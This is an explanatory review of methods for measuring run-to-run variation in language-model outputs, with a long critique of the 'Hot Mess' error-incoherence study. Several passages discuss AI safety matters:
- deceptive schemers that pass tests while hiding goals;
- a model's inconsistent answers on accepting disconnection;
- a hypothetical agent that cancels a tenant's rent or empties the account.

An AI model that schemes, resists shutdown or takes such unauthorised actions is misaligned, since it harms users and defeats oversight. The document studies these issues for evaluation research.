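Entropy depends on how the software sorts a whole set of replies, so a test of pairs alone isn't enough. McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer each question in their set 100 times. The set has 131 short questions, each with several acceptable answers. One person sorted the replies by meaning, and the team compared those groups with groups made by an entailment model, GPT-4o-mini acting as an entailment judge, and several ways of clustering embeddings.

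The table covers the questions where the person found more than one meaning. The last column is the normalized mutual information, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much one set of groups reveals about the other.

| Method | Pairs treated as the person treated them | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 85% | 0.64 |
| Language model | 84% | 0.72 |
| Embeddings, strictest cutoff | 82% | 0.71 |
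| Embeddings, loosest cutoff | 66% | 0.27 |
| Embeddings, automatic clustering | 69% | 0.52 |

The top three methods are too close to rank using one annotator's labels. On another measure of agreement between groupings, an embedding method with a fairly strict cutoff scored slightly higher than the others. The bigger risk with embeddings is choosing the wrong cutoff, and finding the right one requires some human labels.

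Even the best methods classified about 15% of pairs differently from the annotator. Errors at that rate can make a consistent model look much more variable than it is. The test was also easy, because each question could be answered in a few words and it was usually obvious which answers were different. Two replies to the tenant can give the same rent but different deadlines, and an annotator would need a rule for deciding whether they count as different.

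### Different rules for different tasks

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) defines when two outputs count as different for eight types of task. Two pieces of creative writing differ if they have different creative elements, such as plot or genre. Two answers to a math problem differ if they use different solution strategies, and two pieces of advice differ if they express different views.

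To test the rules, 22 people labeled 105 pairs of GPT-4o replies as the same or different. Half saw the rule for the task, and the others had only a general instruction to mark replies that a user would find meaningfully different. The majority votes of the two groups had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that the rules are close to how people judge differences without them.

Three language models then judged the pairs using the rules. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority vote of the people who had not seen the rules. The correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for a measure of shared vocabulary, and 0.28 for a measure based on compression.

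The gap between the judges and the embeddings is smaller than their correlations with the human labels suggest. Those labels had only two values, so a graded score without ties can't have a Spearman correlation above about 0.87 with them, even if it separates the two kinds of pair perfectly, whereas a judge that outputs "same" or "different" can reach 1. Some of the pairs also came from prompts that told GPT-4o to vary its replies in exactly the way the rule described, which probably made the judges' task easier.

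The results for each type of task are based on 15 pairs. On advice, all three judges matched the majority on every pair. That is encouraging for questions like the tenant's, although one example of an advice task is what to buy for Mother's Day. On creative writing, the judges' correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, and the correlation for embedding distance was 0.79. People also agreed with one another less on creative writing, on 74% of labels compared with 90% overall.

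A single rule can cover many tasks if it refers to what the user wants. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent under this rule. The authors labeled 1,100 pairs this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier matched their labels on 79% of the remaining 100. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore all diverged from the human labels.

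Whether a trained classifier beats a language model seems to depend on whose labels they have to match. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a similar classifier on the same labels, and it was right on 78% of the held-out pairs, more than GPT-4o or o1-mini. In Jain's study, where new people supplied the labels, the NoveltyBench classifier had a correlation of only 0.60, and the judges with task rules did far better. The classifiers may have learned conventions that other annotators don't share, and the rules may have helped the judges. Either way, it makes sense to test a comparison function on labels from people who apply the study's own criterion.

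### When people want variety

Variation is fine when a model writes ten different poems or suggests several good plans for a weekend. A model can also vary too little. McCabe's team found that the number of different answers GPT-4o-mini gave to a question was only weakly related to how many correct answers existed.

The 13 researchers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* described several uses for varied outputs. Two worked on creative writing and wanted to offer people a range of directions for a story. Five used models to generate data, such as invented movie reviews, and uniform data was a serious problem for them. One was building a set of simulated scientific experts and saw no point in several experts who all gave the same advice. Another wanted the spread of a model's outputs to match the spread of real people's answers.

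The researchers regarded randomness as a liability in systems that serve the public. They wanted the meaning or logic of the outputs to stay stable, but the style and phrasing could vary.

A criterion tied to the user's purpose can separate what must stay the same from what may vary. A charity that advises tenants in Leeds might require every reply to warn that withholding rent can lead to eviction. It might accept either a formal complaint or the lawful procedure for deducting repair costs, and ignore tone and order. If one of ten replies lacks the warning, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree on that point, a rate of 0.20, and the charity should treat that disagreement as a fault. The disagreement rate for recommendations is still worth reporting, but a high rate isn't a defect in itself.

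Zhang's team went further and combined variety with quality in a single score. It assumes that a user asks for another output with probability p each time, and that an output equivalent to an earlier one is worth nothing:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × (quality of output i if it is new, otherwise 0)

Here k is the number of outputs, and the team set p to 0.8. Among models from 2024, Llama 3.2 1B gave an average of 6.7 different outputs out of ten, and GPT-4o gave 2.9. GPT-4o had the higher utility, 3.3 compared with 2.8, because a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer) rated its outputs higher.

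This score suits someone looking for ideas but not someone who needs dependable advice. Ten equivalent replies rated 8 out of 10 for quality have a utility of only 1.8, while ten different replies rated 2 have a utility of 2.0, even though the tenant would be much better off with the first set.

### Where a criterion based on purpose fails

The NoveltyBench rule asks whether a user would benefit from seeing a second output, which mixes difference with quality. Suppose one run tells a tenant in England to keep paying rent, and the next says to stop. The tenant could lose their home by following the second reply, so seeing it is arguably no benefit. Taken literally, the rule would then count the two replies as equivalent and miss the most important difference between them. For advice, it is safer to ask whether the tenant would act differently depending on which reply they read.

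Whether a reader benefits from a second reply can also depend on which one they read first. Someone who has read a short reply may learn from a longer one that includes the same advice, but wouldn't learn from the short one after reading the longer one. The groups can therefore depend on the order in which outputs are processed. Zhang's software also compares each new output with a randomly chosen member of each group, so regrouping the same outputs could give a different count.

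People who use the same prompt for different purposes may disagree about which outputs count as different. One interviewed researcher noticed that a model's stories about a boy and his pet had many different plots but were always about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether that made them similar. Under the NoveltyBench rule they are different, because the plots differ. Someone using the stories as training data might care more about the repeated names. The interviewed researchers had no agreed unit for measuring variation in text and mostly relied on their impressions from reading the outputs.

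Such impressions depend on how the outputs are displayed. In an experiment for the same paper, people judged which of two sets of outputs was more diverse, and the set sampled at the higher temperature counted as the right answer. They were 12 percentage points more accurate when they saw the outputs merged into a graph of shared and diverging phrases than when they read them as a list. On questions about specific details, they did better with the list. A study that uses human judgments as its standard should therefore report how it displayed the outputs and what criterion it gave people.

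Finally, a criterion based on what one user needs can miss unequal treatment of different users. Suppose a council uses a model to decide which tenants get an urgent inspection, and ten tenants in the same situation apply. If six get an inspection and four don't, the variation is a problem, even though each decision may be defensible on its own and no tenant sees more than one. For decisions like these, the organization responsible for treating similar cases alike has to set the criterion.

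## Splitting error into a systematic and an erratic part

Once the charity in Leeds decides that every reply must warn about eviction, it has a partial answer key. It can then distinguish a model that omits the warning in one reply out of ten from a model that always omits it. With a standard like this, a researcher can split a model's error into bias, the error that all runs share, and variance, the error that changes from run to run.

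Statisticians usually apply this split to training, by training a model many times and comparing the copies. In the study that also measured embedding variance on open-ended questions, Hägele and colleagues instead reran one trained model on the same task.

### Bias and variance on one question

Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is correct. We represent A as (1, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0) and C as (0, 0, 1). The error of a run is the squared distance between its answer and the correct answer, which is 0 if the run is right and 2 if it is wrong.

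Let x be the answer in one run, μ the average answer over all runs, and y the target. Since x − y = (x − μ) + (μ − y),

‖x − y‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ − y‖² + 2(x − μ)·(μ − y)

The last term averages to zero over the runs because the deviations from μ cancel out. The first term averages to the variance. The second term is the squared bias, which is the same for every run. The average error is therefore the squared bias plus the variance.

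| Answers over many runs | Average answer | Bias | Variance | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half B, half C | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Half A, half B | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the model that splits evenly between B and C, the squared distance from the average answer to the target is 1² + 0.5² + 0.5², or 1.5. Each answer's squared distance from the average is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. This model is wrong in every run, yet a quarter of its error counts as variance because it gives two different wrong answers.

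A model that splits evenly between A and B has a much smaller bias, because half its answers are right. Its variance is the same, because both models give two answers, each in half of the runs. Distinguishing the two models therefore requires comparing their answers with the target.

### Why outputs alone can't reveal bias

Changing the target y changes the bias but not the outputs, so the variance stays the same. Any score computed only from the outputs also stays the same, so it can't measure bias. More runs don't help, because they only improve the estimate of μ.

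The tenant's ten replies make this concrete. For single choices like these, the variance is the disagreement rate without the small-sample correction. It is 0.62 here, and multiplying by 10/9 gives the earlier figure of 0.69. Now suppose that exactly one of the three recommendations is right:

| Right advice | Bias | Variance | Average error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep paying | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 62% |
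| Withhold the rent | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.40 | 44% |
| Repair and deduct | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.60 | 39% |

The model's error is mostly erratic if the right advice is to keep paying rent and mostly systematic if it is to repair and deduct, but we can't tell from the replies which advice is right.

If exactly one option is correct, the outputs set a minimum for the bias. Bias is lowest when the most common answer is the correct one, so here it is at least 0.38. If all ten replies agree, the minimum is zero, and the actual bias is either 0, if the advice is right every time, or 2, if it is wrong every time.

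The split also assumes a single target. If paying and deducting are both sound advice, a model that alternates between them makes no mistakes, but choosing either one as the target gives it an error of 1. The average output can also be meaningless, since no usable advice lies halfway between "pay the rent" and "withhold the rent".

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge these limits, writing that bias is defined only relative to a target. They used multiple-choice answers, unit tests and mathematical objectives instead of language-model judges so that their measures would be well defined and comparable.

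### What the Hot Mess study measured

The study's main measure is *error-incoherence*, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means the model's errors are the same in every run, and a value near 1 means nearly all of its error is erratic. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They also trained small models of their own.

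| Task | Target | What was repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge) | The correct option | Three runs with each of ten sets of example questions |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 software repairs | Passing every unit test | 30 runs |
| Safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected | The option labeled as aligned | 30 runs |
| Synthetic optimizer | The lowest point of a mathematical function | One run from each of 4,096 starting points |

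Two of these designs don't isolate variation between runs. On GPQA and MMLU, the examples in the prompt changed along with the random draws, so the variance includes the effect of the prompt. In the synthetic task, the models always chose the most probable token, so the spread must come from the different starting points.

For the multiple-choice questions, the team's main version of the split uses logarithms instead of squared distances. The Claude and OpenAI models gave a probability for each option, and a run's error is −ln of the probability it gave to the right one. Suppose two runs on a two-option question give the right option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their errors are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The average prediction is the geometric mean of the two runs' probabilities for each option, rescaled so that the options add up to 1, which gives each option 0.5. The error of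 that prediction, ln 2 or 0.69, is the bias. The remaining 0.51 of the average error is the variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.42.

For the software repairs, the team recorded which unit tests each run passed. If a test passes in a fraction q of the runs, its average error is 1 − q, its bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals q, the pass rate. Tests that pass in 90% and 10% of runs therefore score 0.9 and 0.1, although their results vary equally from run to run.

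The team resampled from 100 o3-mini answers per question and found that 30 samples were enough for stable averages over all the questions. They caution that estimates for a single question may not stabilize at 30, because further samples continue to include new rare answers.

### Longer reasoning

The study's most robust finding is that a model's error-incoherence is higher on questions it reasons about for longer. On SWE-bench, the team used the number of actions instead of reasoning length. o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence at low action counts and the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, error-incoherence was nearly the same for Qwen3 models of every size and rose at nearly the same rate, even though the larger models were more accurate.

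According to the paper's abstract, this holds across all tasks and frontier models. That claim is a little too strong for the safety questions, because the plots for the multiple-choice version leave out question sets with no noticeable trend.

Models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the team split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, though both halves were about equally accurate.

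*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, accepts the correlation but not the conclusion about models. It points out that a short argument may plausibly support fewer of the options than a long one. If so, longer answers would scatter more because of the questions, regardless of which model was reasoning.

Another result from the study suggests that length is not the cause. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning by itself made errors vary more, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence. The team suspects that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes, which could mask some harm from length. Still, unusually long reasoning on a question looks more like a sign that the model is struggling than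 a cause of variation in its errors.

The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the squared-error version of bias stayed the same. If a model started with a bias and variance of 0.5 each, averaging 32 runs would cut the variance to 0.016 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03. Almost all the remaining error would be systematic, and more averaging couldn't remove it.

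Agents can rarely use averaging. Someone can average ten probability estimates before acting on them, but not a rent payment that went through and one that the agent canceled. Hägele et al. make the same point about actions that can't be undone.

### Larger models

The results on model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, error-incoherence fell as Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the team calls that trend noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also tended to rise with size for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3.

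The LessWrong user RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's abstract emphasizes the few settings where larger models did worse. With Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell as model size increased on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly on the fifth.

Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, replied that two of its three main settings show a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But neither of those two involved rerunning a language model on the same question. One is the synthetic optimizer, and the other is a 2023 survey in which four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by how well a single set of goals explained their behavior. The survey shows that people see more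 intelligent entities as less single-minded, which has little to do with whether a model repeats its answers.

The synthetic optimizer experiment is a more direct test of a different question. The team trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The team concludes that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small models missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they aimed at something else. That seems right, since the study reports that small models stall when they can no longer follow the correct path. Bias measures how far the average result is from the target, and either cause can increase it.

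### A ratio that rises with accuracy

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be high even when a model hardly ever fails. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which has an error-incoherence of about 0.999. RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would still be a much better position, because any goal the model pursued by mistake would be less likely to stay the same across runs or over time.

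The reply is reasonable about the form errors take, but someone deciding whether to use the model also needs to know how often they happen. Reporting bias and variance separately, along with their ratio, would show both.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more serious problem. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the study's code. The last column below gives the squared-error version for comparison.

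| Right answer (A) | Wrong answer (B) | Wrong answer (C) | Error-incoherence, study's code | Error-incoherence, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

Two models that each depart from their usual answer once in nine runs can get very different scores. A model gets the maximum score if its usual answer is right, but a very low one if its usual answer is wrong. A model that leans toward the right answer, with its nine answers split 4, 3, 2, even scores higher than one that answers at random (3, 3, 3).

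The logarithms make this worse. When each run gives only a letter, the code assigns each other option a probability of about 10⁻¹². The geometric mean then puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias almost vanishes and the code counts nearly all the error as variance. The squared-error version is less extreme, but it also gives the more accurate model the higher score.

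Over a whole set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of runs that depart from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of runs that are wrong. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. On 50 questions it is right nine times and wrong once, and on the other 50 it gives the same wrong answer every time. Fifty runs depart from the most common answer and 550 are wrong, so its error-incoherence is 0.09. A larger model answers the same questions ten times each and makes only 25 errors, each on a different question, so its error-incoherence is 25/25, or 1. The larger model departs from its most common answer half as often and makes 95% fewer errors, but its error-incoherence is 11 times as high.

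Graham and colleagues then applied other measures to the same data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. But all four of the other measures were lower for the largest model in every family:

- the entropy of the answers;
- how often two runs disagree;
- how often a run departs from the most common answer;
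- how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right.

They found the same pattern on GPQA.

These results are compatible with the original ones. Larger models vary less from run to run, but their consistent errors may shrink even faster, leaving variance as a larger share of the remaining error. Sohl-Dickstein had already stressed that error-incoherence is separate from how total error changes with capability. The first three measures on the list, though, are more relevant to how much a model's behavior varies, and they need no answer key.

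The same problem doesn't explain the result on reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer, and lower accuracy tends to reduce the ratio. The ratio rose anyway, so the errors on those questions do seem to be more scattered.

### Different actions, same goal

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of zero. RobertM points out that this makes both a rock and a broken model that ignores its input "coherent". Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but said that the score is undefined for a rock until someone specifies an objective and a way to compare outcomes. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model is pursuing anything. A model that always picks B because it misunderstands the question has the same bias as one that always picks B in pursuit of the wrong goal, though the study's opening figure links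 bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because varied actions can serve one goal. A commenter on RobertM's post notes that the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often is playing perfectly, but would look erratic by any measure of variance over moves.

Suppose the tenant's agent wrongly decides to save money by stopping the rent payment. In half of the runs it cancels the payment, and in the other half it empties the account first, so the payment fails. If the target is to leave the payment alone and the researcher compares actions, this is the earlier case of half B and half C, with a bias of 1.5, a variance of 0.5 and an error-incoherence of 0.25. If the researcher compares only whether the rent got paid in the same runs, the bias is 2, and the variance and error-incoherence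 are both 0. If the agent had ten equally common ways of stopping the payment, comparing actions would give an error-incoherence of 0.45.

The split between systematic and erratic error therefore depends on the equivalence criterion as well as the target.

Another commenter defends the link between variance and confusion, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal has no reason to act randomly unless randomizing works at least as well as the best single action. Such a system is therefore likely to fail consistently when there is one best route to its goal. But an agent often has several equally good routes, as in the rent example, and then its actions reveal little about how stable its goal is.

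### Tasks that leave no room for scheming

Hägele's team concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. RobertM objects that the paper nearly rules out deceptive schemers by assumption. These are models that behave well under test while secretly pursuing another goal. Sohl-Dickstein says such a model fits the framework easily, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers don't want, which is bias.

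This is correct once the model acts on its hidden goal. But during a test, a successful schemer gives the right answers, so it adds nothing to the bias or the variance. It would also gain little from getting science questions wrong or failing unit tests. The safety questions are closer to a situation where it could gain something, but they only record what a model says it would do. In the paper's example, Sonnet 4 answered a safety question about being disconnected, and its choice switched between the two options in almost every sample. The team picked this example as one of the most variable cases in the data.

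*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, describes software tasks such as SWE-bench as mild because they allow retries, supply good context and rarely involve a single disastrous action. The author also argues that one variance figure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction from early in a long task, fail to look for a fact that would have stopped it, or take in everything relevant and still choose badly. One way to test for the first cause is to repeat the instruction just before the decision and see whether the failure disappears. The author expects lost instructions to explain most of the variance, but offers no data.

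### What the authors revised

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied under RobertM's post that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The study had not examined other kinds of coherence, such as whether a model's errors within a single run are related. Sohl-Dickstein also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, and apologized for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

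The revisions mostly changed the wording. The abstract listed by the ICLR conference describes models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason. The later version applies this claim to their failures instead and renames the measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". The revised blog post calls the measure's relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" and adds that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals.

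A caption in the revised post still says that larger and more intelligent systems are often more incoherent in their errors. The paper's revised abstract also still suggests that future AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments are weak evidence for this prediction, because they gave models little opportunity to pursue such a goal.

### Tests on newer models

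Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, but measured contradiction instead of error-incoherence. To exclude variation caused by an ambiguous question or by a model having no preference, they wrote 175 short questions with clear meanings, each with either high stakes or a clear-cut answer. One question was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, answered each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8, itself one of the 16, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together.

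The average entropy was 0.06 nats, or 1.06 effective positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. By contrast, a version of GPT-4.1 that the team trained on insecure code averaged 0.89 nats.

The low figures partly reflect the design. The team told the judge that finding no contradiction is a valid and common result, and chose a measure that flags only glaring cases. Across all the models tested, the judge found an average of 1.5 groups per question, while clustering the embeddings of the same answers gave 6.3. The team acknowledges that its choice of questions may favor the standard models, and that a low score doesn't prove a model coherent. Repeating the judge's work in a different order changed little, and a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed on whether a set contained more than one position for 92% of the sets.

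Many of the questions have an obviously better answer, but this test measures only spread, so it would miss a model that always told the driver it was fine to drive. Consistent errors like that may matter more as models improve. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that wrong answers concentrate more on a single option in larger models, and *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning has a similar effect within one model.

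## Errors that every run repeats, and partial substitutes for an answer key

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term *self-consistent error* for a wrong answer that a model gives in every run. Telling the driver each time that it is fine to drive would be an example.

Their definition is strict. The model answers a question once at temperature 0 and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. An error is self-consistent if the first answer is wrong and an entailment model classifies all 16 answers as equivalent in meaning. If even one differs, the error counts as inconsistent. A wrong answer that a model gives 95% of the time would therefore count as inconsistent 54% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 15 later answers differs.

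### How common these errors are

Tan's team counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

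The team then tested whether semantic entropy could be used to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. Across four models and both sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

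That failure was close to inevitable, because self-consistent errors are by definition the ones that don't vary between runs. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so they can look more doubtful than the errors. Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones, even though the team had trained it on labeled answers to the same set of questions.

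Newer models also make many errors of this kind. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four financial datasets, mostly professional exams. The models answered each original question and three altered versions of it, for example with the options reordered or irrelevant details added. About 60% of the wrong answers scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Answers would probably vary less across plain reruns than across altered questions, but four answers give a model fewer chances to differ than Tan's 16.

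In that study, highly consistent answers were still wrong less often than the rest, about 6% of the time compared with 34%. But they made up 90% of all answers, so they included most of the errors.

Consistency can be a much weaker guide to correctness on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 50 runs per question on graduate-level science. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but about equally accurate.

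### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether reasoning contributes to repeated errors. Two Qwen3 models let users turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi ran both models in both modes, along with four other models, on 1,171 questions. Eight runs per question gave 74,944 answers, half of them from the Qwen3 models.

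The study's main measure is the *collision index*, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. If n runs are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

C is one minus the disagreement rate among the wrong runs. Suppose the only right advice for the tenant were to keep paying rent. Five replies would then be wrong. Three of these recommend withholding rent and two recommend repair-and-deduct, so C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. If all five gave the same wrong advice, C would be 1.

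Althoubi averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong runs:

| Questions | 8B model, reasoning off | 8B model, reasoning on | 32B model, reasoning off | 32B model, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
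| MMLU-Pro (general, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would show more collisions with reasoning on about once in 1,024 tries. These ten are not fully independent, because they involve only two models from one family. Several of the individual differences could also be due to chance.

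Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes made errors on different sets of questions. On MATH-500, the smaller model had at least two wrong runs on 25 questions with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only the questions where both modes had at least two wrong runs. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions, by a median of 0.12.

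With reasoning, the share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. But on the questions a model still gets wrong, its runs are less likely to contradict one another, so rerunning is less likely to reveal the error.

This result and the finding by Hägele and colleagues that errors are more scattered when models reason for longer may both hold, although they seem to conflict. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning, whereas Althoubi compared reasoning with none. Wrong answers may coincide more once a model reasons at all, yet scatter more when its reasoning runs long. The two studies also use different measures. If a model alternates between the right answer and a single wrong one, half of its squared error comes from variance, but its collision index is 1.

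### What spread alone proves

The sizes of the groups can prove that some runs are wrong, provided we know how many of the groups could be acceptable. Suppose at most k of them are. Those groups can't contain more runs than the k largest groups do, so all the other runs must be wrong:

error rate ≥ 1 − combined share of the k largest groups

The tenant's ten replies fall into groups of five, three and two.

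| Groups that could be acceptable | Minimum error rate for the tenant | Minimum if all ten replies agree |
|---|---|---|
| At most one | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| At most two | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0 |
| Any number | 0 | 0 |

Setting k requires knowledge of the task, and people may disagree about its value. Suppose a model decides one of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's appeals for one party in 12 runs and for the other in eight. If the law supports only one verdict, at least 40% of the runs are wrong. If the law supports either verdict, as their legal expert's reading of the replies might suggest, the split doesn't show that any run is wrong. Fischman (2014) draws the same distinction for human judges in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* and argues that data on their decisions can support only limited conclusions about error.

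The calculation assumes that each group is either entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable. If the software splits ten phrasings of the same good advice into ten groups, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.9 when the true rate is zero. Merging doubtful groups is therefore safer than splitting them. Small samples tend to make the minimum slightly too low, which is the cautious direction, because the largest group's share of a small sample is on average slightly above its true share.

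Spread never sets a maximum below 100%, because every group could be wrong.

### Comparing with other models

A second model can reveal an error that the first one always makes, if it doesn't make the same error. Comparing two models from 2024, Tan's team found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) likewise describes disagreement between models as a complement to variation within one model.

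Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In the finance study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 items, about 3.5 times as many as independent errors would produce. The overlap Tan found may be low partly because the definition requires all 16 answers from each model to match.

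Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how correlation limits the value of a second model. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4% of false claims, so disagreement would expose four fifths of the first model's errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept the same 9.8%, and disagreement would expose only about half.

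Choosing a model from another family gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett's team trained simple classifiers to judge claims true or false from the activations of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

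Adding more models has limits too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, also about 5%. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of science questions, every model in the pool failed on the same 12.7% of them, far more than with the options, perhaps because some model is likely to guess right when there are options. Open-ended tasks have no options, so shared failures may also be common there, although models that are all wrong may still disagree with one another.

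Disagreement is more useful for finding doubtful answers than for correcting them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. But models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, and a majority vote was right on only 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

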